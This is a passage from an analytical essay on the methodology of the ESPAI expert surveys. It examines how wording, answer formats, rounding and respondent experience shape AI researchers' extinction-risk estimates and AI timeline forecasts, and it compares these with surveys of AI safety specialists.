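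A much smaller change in the answers doubled the median for the general extinction question, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. In 2023, 47% of respondents had already answered 10% or higher, so three more in every hundred were enough to move the median up to 10%, the next common answer.

Across the three direct questions combined, the share of respondents answering 10% or higher rose from 46.5% in 2023 to the 51% that Portfolio reports for 2024, and the mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. Chance alone would produce a change this large in the share less than 1% of the time, and in the mean about 3% of the time. Researchers who took part in 2024 therefore seem to have been somewhat more worried than those who took part in 2023, but not twice as worried.

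Heaping also makes framing effects look larger among people with an imprecise estimate. A slight push from the wording can move such a person's answer from 5% to 10%. If people reported their estimates to the nearest percentage point, the same push might move the answer only from 7% to 8%.

Some surveys let respondents choose a range instead of a number, but this mostly means that the survey's designers do the rounding instead of the respondents. In the Harvard survey described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median answer before the event fell in the range from 40% to 60%. Someone who thought the risk was 42% would have picked the same option as someone who thought it was 58%, or someone who had no idea and chose the middle.

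### What the rest of the survey suggests

Some AI researchers object to the survey as a whole more than to the wording of any one question. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He says many of the questions come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also objects that some questions make respondents assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher expects, and he thinks almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

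The results don't support the worry that assuming HLMI raises estimates, at least for catastrophe. Only the five-outcome question has respondents assume HLMI, and it produced the lowest mean, below those of the direct questions. This isn't a clean test because the formats also differ, but if the assumption does raise estimates, something else about the five-outcome question lowers them by more.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey focuses on extinction without specifying how it would happen. This is a reasonable complaint about what the answers mean. But the loss-of-control version does specify a general cause, and the people who received it gave higher estimates. Adding a mechanism might therefore make the question clearer without lowering the estimates.

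Dietterich's broader objection is that a respondent who has spent fifteen minutes on questions about dangerous AI might give a higher estimate than one who gets the extinction question without that lead-in. Grace's most relevant reply, in the AI Impacts *FAQ*, addresses a related worry, that people quit the survey because they disapproved of its focus on existential risk. She points out that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example. The direct question about extinction or disempowerment came at the end.

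This shows that the survey doesn't open with extinction, but it only partly answers the charge. The list of everyday risks included a powerful AI system that causes a catastrophe because its goals were set wrong, so the half of respondents who received the list had already seen at least one scenario of the kind Dietterich has in mind. Everyone who reached the direct question, including the half who didn't receive the list, had also seen the five-outcome question, which gave "human extinction" as an example of an extremely bad result.

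The random assignment makes part of the charge testable. AI Impacts could compare the catastrophe estimates of people who first rated the list of risks with those of people who didn't. The first group's estimates should be lower if thinking about misinformation and inequality makes extinction seem less likely by comparison, and higher if a list of dangers makes people more anxious about AI in general. Testing the effect of the whole survey would require another group that received the extinction question first.

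Grace and colleagues ran one small experiment on context, but it used a question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research. Half of the 2023 respondents saw four examples of such research, including work on long-term existential risks. The other half saw a fifth example as well, about finding and reducing bias in AI models. If the original examples had made safety research sound like a concern of people worried about extinction, adding a more everyday one should have changed the answers. The two groups' averages differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce. This shows that not every change in wording moves the answers, but it is weak evidence about extinction estimates, because rating a priority on a five-step scale is easier than estimating a probability, and both groups saw the example about existential risk.

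### Naming a concern without a prompt

In a different survey, O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to describe their main concern in their own words, without suggesting any danger. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. Critics of ESPAI could take this as a sign that the worry about extinction in ESPAI comes mostly from the survey itself.

The two surveys drew on different samples, and Grace considers the newer one weaker. The AI Impacts *FAQ* puts the newer survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI in 2023. It adds that the survey team selected the population in a way that outsiders can't check and apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys. Grace has an obvious interest in the comparison. But even if the 3% is accurate, it doesn't contradict a median catastrophe estimate of 5% or 10%. Portfolio likewise points out that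 a person can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about other problems from day to day. A researcher who is almost certain that AI will spread misinformation and sees a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment could reasonably name misinformation as her main concern.

The open question also lets each person name only one concern, while ESPAI lets people rate every scenario on its list as a serious concern. In the 2024 wave, 83% of respondents thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern. Portfolio reports figures of 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals. Misinformation therefore ranks well above AI catastrophe on the list too, and 46% is higher than 3% partly because people can rate something a serious concern without naming it as their top one.

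*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a format between these two. Its 272 experts each picked, from a list of 24 risks, the three they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. If they had picked at random, about 12.5% would have chosen any given risk. Instead, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common concern, and 21.6% chose "dangerous capabilities". Because the choices were spread across so many risks, a low share for any one risk is weak evidence of how seriously the experts take it. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth when experts in the relevant areas rated the severity of each risk. What people name as a concern is therefore a poor guide to how bad they think it would be, and the 3% in the open survey can't be used as a probability of catastrophe.

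## Asking for a year or for a probability

In ESPAI, wording has its largest effects on forecasts of when AI will arrive. Asking researchers for a year instead of a probability, or about every occupation instead of every task, ought to make little difference, but each change shifts their forecasts by decades.

### From three answers to one curve

In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years it will be until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years format, they say how likely it is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the last figure is 40 years instead of 50. Grace and colleagues say this began as a mistake in an earlier wave, and they kept it so the waves would stay comparable. Each person had the same format for the whole survey, so nobody forecast the same milestone in both.

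In either format, the respondent supplies three points on a curve that gives the probability for every year. Suppose a researcher thinks that, for as long as HLMI hasn't arrived, it has an even chance of arriving in the next 20 years. She gives it 50% within 20 years and 75% within 40, because half of the remaining 50% is 25%. As a formula, her view is

P(HLMI within t years) = 1 − (1/2)^(t/20)

| Format | The survey supplies | She answers |
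|---|---|---|
| Fixed-years | 10, 20 and 40 years | 29%, 50% and 75% |
| Fixed-probabilities | 10%, 50% and 90% | 3, 20 and 66 years |

All her answers lie on one curve, so the question format doesn't change her forecast. She might round 66 years to 65 or 70, but that would hardly matter.

AI Impacts can't average the raw answers of the two groups, because one group supplied years and the other supplied probabilities. It therefore turns each person's three answers into a full curve first. It uses a gamma curve, which starts at 0% on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. Two settings control the curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches out in time. For each respondent, a computer looks for the settings that make this sum as small as possible:

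[F(t₁) − p₁]² + [F(t₂) − p₂]² + [F(t₃) − p₃]²

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the three years, p₁, p₂ and p₃ are their probabilities, and F(t) is the height of the curve at year t. AI Impacts then averages everyone's curves year by year. The headline forecast is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

That year can be far from every respondent's own 50% date. For example, a survey might have only two respondents, whose curves have the same form as the researcher's above. One puts the 50% date 10 years away and the other 100 years away. The average of their curves reaches 50% at 26 years. The first respondent sees an 84% chance that HLMI will have arrived by then, and the second sees a 16% chance. The midpoint between their dates is 55 years away.

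Averaging the dates would be worse, because some people answer "never". In 2023, AI Impacts recorded that answer as 100 million years. Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that the mean raw answer for the time until an even chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. FAOL is the milestone at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts averages probabilities instead, someone who answers "never" adds 0% to every year that matters.

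### The same milestone, twice as far away

In the 2023 survey, the average curve for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years in the fixed-years group. The combined forecast was 24 years, which gives the year 2047. Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years format also produced systematically later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

The curves do not cause this difference. Adamczewski's report, which AI Impacts announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, includes the answers as respondents typed them, and the table gives their medians.

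| Question in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The median respondent who was asked for years gave 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. Among those asked for probabilities, the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. Their median reached 10% at 10 years, compared with 5 years for the first group.

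The effect is just as visible for single occupations. Adamczewski found that a 50% chance of automating retail salespeople by 2043 was the median forecast in the fixed-years format. In the fixed-probabilities format, the same forecast was later than 85% of forecasts.

One possible cause is that the fixed-probabilities format makes doubt harder to express. A researcher who thinks HLMI may never come still has to say when it will be 90% likely, unless she thinks of typing "never". Few people did. Even for FAOL, the mean answer at the 90% level was about a million years, which implies that at most one person in a hundred wrote "never". In the fixed-years format, a doubter can enter low numbers. But this probably affects the late end of the forecasts more than the middle, because a doubter would be in the later half in either format.

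Some people may also have misread the fixed-years question. It asks for the chance that HLMI arrives at any time within 20 years, including the first 10, but a respondent could give a separate probability for each period instead. The invented researcher would then answer 29% for the first ten years, 21% for the next ten and 25% for the twenty after that, and would seem far more doubtful than she is. Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers in which the probability fell over time, which is impossible if people read the question as intended. They removed another 117 in which the three probabilities added up to 100%, from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Misreaders whose numbers rose would have stayed in the data. But the removed answers were less than 4% of the total, so it seems unlikely that enough misreaders remained to double the forecast.

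Partition dependence doesn't explain the difference either. The years 10, 20 and 40 divide the future into four periods, and an even split among them gives HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. People who leaned towards that split would have agreed with the fixed-probabilities group.

Psychologists and decision analysts have compared the two formats outside AI, on quantities whose true values they could check. In *Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (1999), Peter Juslin and colleagues found that people are much more overconfident when they produce a range to fit a given probability than when they judge the probability of a given statement. The ranges they produce tend to be too narrow. If AI researchers do the same, the fixed-probabilities group should put the 10% date too late and the 90% date too early, with less effect on the 50% date.

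The late end of the HLMI answers fits this pattern. The group that supplied years gave a 90% chance within 50 years, while the other group gave only a 50% chance within 40 years. But the early end does not fit, because the group that supplied years also put the 10% date earlier. Their whole forecast was earlier, not just narrower, and the research on overconfidence doesn't explain why.

In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Ali Abbas and colleagues (2008) found a slight but consistent advantage for giving people fixed values and asking for probabilities, as ESPAI's fixed-years questions do. This is a weak reason to lean towards the later HLMI date, which comes from those questions, because a method that works a little better on facts people can check may not work better on events decades away.

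The format matters less for judging how forecasts change over time. To test whether the HLMI forecast had moved between 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues compared only people who had received the fixed-probabilities format in both years, and found a change much too large to be due to chance. They also point out that even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. AI researchers therefore came to expect HLMI sooner, though the specific year 2047 depends on AI Impacts having used each format for half of the sample.

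### Every task or every occupation

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger. The 2024 dates in this table come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the others from Grace and colleagues.

| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

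If anything, FAOL should come first. An occupation is a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The reverse need not hold, because some tasks belong to no occupation. FAOL also requires only that the machines "could be built", while HLMI requires machines that can already do the work. By the subset rule, FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. In every wave, however, the forecasts put FAOL more than half a century after HLMI.

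Averaging and curve-fitting can't account for the gap between HLMI and FAOL either. Among people who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned 1,714 people to HLMI and 774 to FAOL, so the two groups should have held similar views about AI.

The questions do differ in other ways. Only the people asked about HLMI had the instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could therefore allow for wars or other disasters that stop research. But the disasters would have to be very likely. In the fixed-years format, the mean probability within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. Suppose the two groups agreed about everything except disruption, and that a disruption would rule out full automation for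 those 20 years. The chance of one would then have to be

1 − 12.3/34.7 ≈ 65%

It is hard to believe that AI researchers expect this on average.

The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before they forecast FAOL, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and say when machines could do it. Full automation can't come before the last occupation is automated, so these respondents had just considered the hardest case when they forecast FAOL. The HLMI group wasn't asked to do this, and some of them may have pictured typical tasks, such as writing code or translating a text, and overlooked the hardest ones. If so, the later date is the more carefully considered one. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents to name the hardest task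 they can think of before they forecast HLMI.

Some respondents may also have taken "automation" to mean that companies actually replace their workers, which could take decades after the machines exist. Both definitions contain the words "Think feasibility, not adoption", but readers can miss them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If people who study these forecasts can make that mistake, so can researchers filling in a survey. The phrase "machine intelligence" may also make respondents think of office work on a computer, while a list that includes surgeons and truck drivers reminds them that many jobs involve manual work.

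Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, and Portfolio reports that the 2024 paper's team still found it unclear. They treat it as a framing effect insofar as the two questions describe the same event, but allow that respondents may see HLMI and FAOL as less closely connected. A researcher might think that being a good doctor takes more than doing each of a doctor's tasks well. That would give her a coherent reason to put FAOL later, although she would be using "task" more narrowly than AI Impacts does.

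ESPAI also includes an indirect forecast, based on a question about past progress instead of a date or a probability. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At the same pace, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, which is much closer to the HLMI forecast of 24 years than to the FAOL forecast of 93. This gives the earlier date some support, but both milestones depend on the slowest area, which could take much longer than the median one.

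### What the curves add

The curves don't create either gap, but they do affect the published dates. A gamma curve has only two settings, so it generally can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. Adamczewski found that the fit was extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers. In one of his examples, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

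Adamczewski then refitted the data with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, but the averages barely changed. He thinks this may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the effect was so small.

For FAOL, however, any curve has to cover a long period for which half of the respondents gave no estimates. They answered in the fixed-years format, which stops at 50 years, or 2073 for people who answered in 2023, and their median probability by then was only 10%. Their contribution to the 2116 date comes from extending the curves beyond their answers. The other half did give later dates, so 2116 isn't pure extrapolation, but it deserves less confidence than 2047.

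Averaging the forecasts affects the result more than the choice of curve does. Adamczewski found that by 2080 the individual FAOL forecasts formed two large clusters, near 0% and near 100%. The average can't reach 80% while many forecasts remain near 0%, and in the original analysis it reaches 80% only in 2843. He prefers to take the median of the curves in each year, which reduces the influence of extreme forecasts, but he has very low confidence that this is an improvement.

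He also pools the answers about tasks and occupations, with equal weight, into one forecast. Together with his other changes, this gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues for pooling because people will pass on a single number whatever AI Impacts publishes, and they usually choose the earlier one. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. AI Impacts itself led with the HLMI forecast in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and acknowledged that leaving out FAOL biased the result.

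Pooling prevents that kind of selection, but 2073 doesn't answer any question the respondents were asked. The date also depends on weighting the questions equally. The FAOL question deserves more weight if it made people think harder, and less if they mistook it for a question about adoption. Adamczewski acknowledges that, because the answers depend so heavily on the question, purists might prefer to say that "expert opinion is undefined or unstable" rather than that experts disagree. He pools the answers anyway, and points out that AI Impacts had already pooled answers from the two formats.

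### Why the timing gaps don't carry over to catastrophe

AI Impacts never used the fixed-probabilities format for catastrophe, and for most researchers it would make no sense there, because it works only for events that people expect to happen eventually. Someone who puts the total risk at 5% thinks it will never reach 10%, 50% or 90%, so she can't give a year for any of them. No catastrophe estimate therefore corresponds to the 17-year forecast, and there is no reason to assume that the existing estimates are wrong by a factor of two.

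The direct extinction questions are closer to the fixed-years format, since respondents supply a probability. The hundred-year version is essentially a fixed-years question with a single year. For HLMI, respondents asked for a probability gave a 30% chance within 20 years, while those asked for a year gave 50%. So the timing results, if they bear on catastrophe estimates at all, don't suggest that asking for a probability inflates them.

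AI researchers' forecasts about the future of their own field differed by 17 years depending on the question format, and by 69 years depending on whether the question asked about tasks or occupations. This weakens Grace and colleagues' suggestion that training may protect these researchers from large swings, since it evidently doesn't protect them from wording effects in general. For the extinction questions themselves, the gap of about three percentage points between the general and loss-of-control versions is better evidence of how much wording matters.

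Unstable timing forecasts could still affect the catastrophe estimates indirectly. A researcher who has just forecast full automation of labor (FAOL) in 93 years should see less time for a catastrophe within the next hundred years than one who has forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 24. According to AI Impacts, the survey software assigned the timing topic independently of the extinction question, so the public data allow a comparison. If people who had forecast FAOL also gave lower answers to the hundred-year question, the wording of the timing questions would have affected their catastrophe estimates. If their answers were the same, researchers probably don't work out the risk of catastrophe from a date.

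## Whether seniority or safety experience reduces the inconsistency

A question's wording may sway someone who has thought about AI risk for years less than someone who has never considered it. If so, the gaps between answers to ESPAI's differently worded questions would come mostly from people without a settled view, and experienced respondents' answers would deserve more trust.

Experienced researchers' estimates could depend less on wording than newcomers' without being higher or lower on average. Suppose experienced researchers average 15% on both the general question and the loss-of-control question, while newcomers average 13% on one and 17% on the other. If equal numbers answer each question, both groups average 15% overall, so a table of estimates by experience would show no difference, even though only the newcomers' answers depend on the wording. Most of the published results compare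 estimates in this way, so they can't show which group is more sensitive to wording.

### Estimates by seniority

AI Impacts compared respondents by citations, PhD start year, and years in their current field. The table shows the share of each group that, in 2023, put at least a 5% probability on "extremely bad" outcomes in the five-outcome question.

| Group | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
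| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in field | 48.0% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect on these estimates. That fits the figures for citations and PhD dates, where the share of respondents giving 5% or more is always within five points of the overall share. But the share falls steadily with years in the field, to 48.0%, almost ten points below the overall share. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years. If people with at least five years made up about half of the sample, a little over 60% of the less experienced half must have given 5% or more.

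This decline may still be due to chance. AI Impacts doesn't give the size of each group, but it looked up citations for a random sample of only 369 respondents. If 50 of them had 10,000 or more citations, the standard error of that group's share would be about seven points. The figures for years in the field seem to come from a similarly small sample, since a chart of HLMI forecasts by time in the field covers 208 people. If 50 people had 20 or more years in the field, a ten-point difference between their share and the overall share would not be unusual. The groups also overlap, because everyone with 20 years in the field is counted in the 5-year and 10-year groups too. The steady fall is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the three groups were separate.

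Grace and colleagues also found that neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. They compared groups of 36 to 65 people, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

### Estimates by prior thought

Seniority is a poor measure of how much someone has thought about catastrophe. A researcher can publish on computer vision for thirty years without considering whether AI might cause human extinction. ESPAI asks respondents how much they have thought about the effects of advanced AI on society, which is a better measure. Each of the five answer options includes an example.

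| Option | Example given to respondents | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | "I can't remember thinking about this" | about 23%, together with "a little" |
| A little | "It has come up in conversation a few times" | see above |
| A moderate amount | "I read something about it now and again" | about 36% |
| A lot | "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic" | about 31% |
| A great deal | "This has been a particular interest of mine" | 10.3% |

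Only the last share was published. The others are estimates based on group sizes in Grace and colleagues' appendix (621 people for the lowest two options combined and 1,113 for the highest two). These estimates assume that about 2,700 people answered the question.

The group sizes may be unreliable, because other numbers in the same table can't be right. In the table, 71% of people who had thought a lot or a great deal gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But Grace and colleagues also report a median of 5% for both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The 71% also conflicts with the overall results. If both percentages were correct, these two groups would include nearly all of the respondents who gave 10% or more, leaving almost none among the roughly 970 people who had thought a moderate amount.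 The table is therefore not reliable evidence that reflection makes researchers much more worried.

The medians on the direct extinction questions suggest a smaller difference. They were 9% for people who had thought a lot or a great deal and 5% for those who had thought little. Because answers bunch at 5% and 10%, a median of 9% means that just under half of the first group probably answered 10% or higher, compared with 46.5% of the whole sample. That share was therefore only about three points higher in the first group than in the whole sample, although the group's median was almost twice that of people who had thought little.

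Choosing "a lot" comes close to reporting a formed view, and about 41% of respondents chose it or the option above it. Nearly a quarter had discussed the topic a few times at most, and few of them are likely to have had a probability in mind before the survey. The largest remaining group had read about the topic now and again, so they may or may not have had a view.

But a researcher can have strong views on the topic, such as that companies are careless with AI or that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, without ever having put a number on the risk. People may also overstate how settled their views are. In a separate question, 56% of those asked said they disagreed at least moderately with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will exist. That suggests they had some view on the timing, yet the HLMI forecasts still depended heavily on the answer format.

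Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5% median as the headline result, which is a good reason to doubt that the result came from worried researchers taking part in large numbers. But the match also weakens the case that the headline result represents considered judgment. These respondents may have picked up a rough sense of the risk from colleagues and the news. Or 5% may be what people write when they think an event is unlikely but don't want to dismiss it. If so, some of the respondents who had thought more could have chosen it for the same reason.

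### Testing sensitivity to wording

To find out whether experience reduces sensitivity, researchers have to calculate the frame gap separately for experienced respondents and for everyone else, and then subtract one from the other:

D = (L₁ − G₁) − (L₂ − G₂)

L is the mean answer to the loss-of-control question and G is the mean answer to the general question. The number 1 marks experienced respondents and 2 marks the rest. D is the interaction, which is the difference L − G among experienced respondents minus the same difference among the rest. If D is negative, the wording has less effect on experienced people.

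The comparisons that Grace and colleagues publish don't include this calculation, but anyone can attempt it with the anonymized answers. The difficulty is the number of people. Suppose "experienced" means the 10.3% who had thought a great deal, and that they were spread evenly across the versions of the question. About 136 of them would have received the general version and 68 the loss-of-control version. With the same spread of answers as in the full groups, the standard error of their frame gap would be

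√(23²/136 + 26²/68) ≈ 3.7 percentage points.

That is larger than the 3.2-point gap between the two questions. The standard error of D is slightly larger, at 3.9 points, because the gap among the other respondents is also uncertain. Even if experience removed the wording effect completely, a standard statistical test would detect this only about 15% of the time. To raise the chance to 80%, AI Impacts would need about 26,000 respondents, more than the 18,459 working addresses it had in 2023.

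A broader definition of experience makes an effect easier to detect. If the definition includes everyone who had thought "a lot", the test would have about a 61% chance of detecting an effect that removes the gap. But the chance falls to 13% if experience only halves the gap, which seems more plausible. A result that isn't statistically significant would therefore be very weak evidence that experience has no effect.

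Other wording effects in the survey are larger and easier to test. One is the 7.2-point gap between the general and five-outcome questions. Nearly everyone in the general group answered both, so differences in how worried people are overall mostly cancel out. Another is a gap of at least 15 points in the timing questions for HLMI. Among people asked for years, the average curve passed 50% after 17 years, so it was above 50% at 20 years. People asked for probabilities gave an average of 34.7% at 20 years. One group had 875 people and the other had 837.

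The table shows how often a test would detect that experience removes or halves each gap. "Narrow" refers to the 10.3% who had thought a great deal, and "broad" to the roughly 41% who had thought at least a lot.

| Wording effect | Gap in points | Narrow, removed | Narrow, halved | Broad, removed | Broad, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control against general | 3.2 | 15% | 7% | 61% | 13% |
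| General against five-outcome | 7.2 | 97% | 45% | over 99% | 94% |
| HLMI within 20 years, by format | 15 | 85% | 29% | over 99% | 78% |

The table's figures are based on an assumed standard deviation for the differences between each person's two answers, which is 23 points for the general and five-outcome questions and 35 points for the HLMI forecasts. Other assumptions would change the exact percentages, but the loss-of-control comparison would remain by far the weakest of the three.

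The comparison with the five-outcome question is the most useful because that question is also about catastrophe. The published medians allow a rough version of this comparison. People who had thought little had a median of 5% on both types of question. Those who had thought a lot or a great deal had a median of 5% on the five-outcome question and 9% on the direct questions. At face value, the gap was larger among people who had thought more. This is weak evidence, because answers cluster at round numbers and the median can stay at 5% even when many answers change. But it doesn't support the idea that prior thought makes catastrophe estimates more consistent.

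A test on the timing questions could show whether experienced researchers are less sensitive to wording in general. It would be less direct evidence about catastrophe, since a researcher can know her field well enough to forecast its progress consistently and still have no settled estimate of extinction risk. ESPAI also has a question about how much respondents have thought about when HLMI will arrive, and 7.6% answered "a great deal". That would be a better measure of experience for the timing test, though it gives a smaller group.

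Citations are even less useful for such a test. Splitting the sample of 369 people by question leaves roughly 176 for the general version and 88 for the loss-of-control version. These groups are too small to detect the 3.2-point gap overall, let alone a difference between senior and junior researchers. Because the published answers are anonymous, outsiders can't look up citations for the other respondents.

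Even in a larger sample, people with higher estimates may show larger gaps simply because their estimates are higher. If a wording raises every estimate by a fifth, it adds one percentage point to an estimate of 5% and four to an estimate of 20%. Researchers should therefore compare the gaps as proportions as well as in percentage points. AI Impacts can randomly assign wordings, but it can't randomly assign how many years people have spent thinking about the subject. If experienced people proved more consistent, that thinking might have helped them, or people who are careful with probabilities might be more drawn to the subject.

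### Specialists in AI safety

People who work on AI safety have usually thought about catastrophe far more than the average ESPAI respondent. If knowledge of the subject produces settled estimates, question wording should change their answers less.

In May 2021, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, including staff at MIRI, OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Forty-four people replied. The first question was how likely the future is to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical research on AI safety. The second was how likely the future is to be drastically worse because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them want. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for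 the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

Each of these people answered both versions, unlike the ESPAI respondents who received a single extinction question. The difference between their answers isn't necessarily a framing effect, because either event could happen without the other. For example, researchers could solve the technical problem and companies could ignore the solution. A resulting disaster would come from AI systems that don't do what people want, but it wouldn't be caused by too little research.

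Several respondents explained their answers in this way. One gave 20% on the question about research and 50% on the other, and attributed the difference to the importance of how companies deploy AI, which the research question left out. Another gave 10% on the research question and 5% on the other, reasoning that an enormous research effort might also help people avoid failures of coordination. These respondents adjusted their estimates to what each question included, which someone making up a number on the spot would be less likely to do.

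But many respondents said their numbers were uncertain or unstable, or that they might answer differently if they spent more time on the question. One gave ranges of 10% to 50% for one question and 10% to 90% for the other instead of single numbers. Another gave a 50% chance of a disaster from AI systems not doing what people want, but added that it might be 15% on a narrower reading of the question. This person had thought carefully about the question, and the answer still depended on a detail that a short survey question can easily leave open.

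Around the same time, another team surveyed 75 people from a similar community about the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI. Their definition included deliberate misuse and bad decisions about how to use AI, so it covered more causes than the MIRI researcher's question about AI systems not doing what people want. By the subset rule, the broader question should have produced estimates at least as high, but its median was 10% and its mean 23%, compared with 30% and 40% for the narrower question. ESPAI's loss-of-control and general questions differed in the same direction, but by much less.

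This comparison is far less reliable than ESPAI's, because nobody assigned people to the two surveys at random. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in the MIRI researcher's survey, but only 1 of 43 in the other. Their mean answer to the question about AI systems not doing what people want was 80%. Without MIRI staff and the people who named no employer, the median was 26% and the mean 28%. Differences in who took part therefore explain much of the gap between the surveys' means, but less of the gap between their medians.

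The answer formats could explain some of the rest. The MIRI researcher let people enter any probability, while the other team offered 33 options, of which 14 were below 10% and only two were above 90%. If safety specialists show partition dependence, such a list would pull their answers down. The two surveys also defined the outcome differently, and "existential catastrophe" may sound more extreme than a future that is drastically worse than it could have been. The surveys can't separate these causes, but they give no reason to assume that specialists are unaffected by wording.

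In a survey from February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and related fields, all attending the same summit, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%, more than twice the 14.4% mean for ESPAI's hundred-year question. Much of this difference probably comes from who attended. People who think the risk is high are more likely to work on reducing it, and the organisers invited people who already did such work. The higher number therefore doesn't show that learning more about AI safety raises a person's estimate.

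The specialists disagreed with one another about as much as AI researchers in general did. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24 points, compared with 23 points among the researchers who received ESPAI's general question. This disagreement isn't evidence of unformed views, since people can hold firm but opposite opinions.

Everyone at the summit received the same wording, so the results can't show whether different wording would have changed their estimates. But their comments show that they understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One person didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still have a major influence, even if humans as they exist today are gone. Another put extinction alone below 10% and saw a significant further chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. A third questioned how much control most people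 have over their lives even today. If specialists give the same term different meanings, more knowledge of AI safety won't by itself remove the ambiguity in ESPAI's extinction questions.

The same survey asked when more than 90% of the occupations in the 2025 economy would be automatable. Its definition closely followed ESPAI's question about full automation of labor, including the instruction to think about feasibility and not adoption. The median date for a 50% chance was 2033, decades before ESPAI's dates for FAOL. One respondent said their estimate would have been only one to three years earlier if the question had covered computer jobs alone, so including physical work added far less than half a century for this person. But the summit's question left out the hardest tenth of occupations, and most of the people there probably already expected rapid progress, so it isn't a direct test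 of the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

To measure specialists' sensitivity to wording properly, researchers would have to give them ESPAI's own questions. If separate groups answered the general and loss-of-control versions, detecting a 3.2-point gap 80% of the time would take about 1,800 people, many more than any of these surveys reached. If each person answered both versions, about 80 people would be enough, assuming the differences between their two answers had a standard deviation of 10 points. The two questions would have to be far enough apart that respondents didn't remember their first answer and adjust the second to match.

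## Whether answers hold over time and after debate

Researchers can also look for unformed views by asking the same person the same question twice. Someone who makes up an answer on the spot will often give a different one a year later, and the political scientist Philip Converse built a theory of made-up answers on this pattern. The test can mislead, since new evidence may change a considered answer, and someone with no view may say 5% both times because that is her usual number for anything unlikely.

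### Stable medians and changing people

The median answer to ESPAI's general extinction question was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but this is only weak evidence that individuals' answers were stable. If five people answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% one year, and the first two swapped answers with the last two the next year, the median would still be 5%.

| Person | First survey | Second survey |
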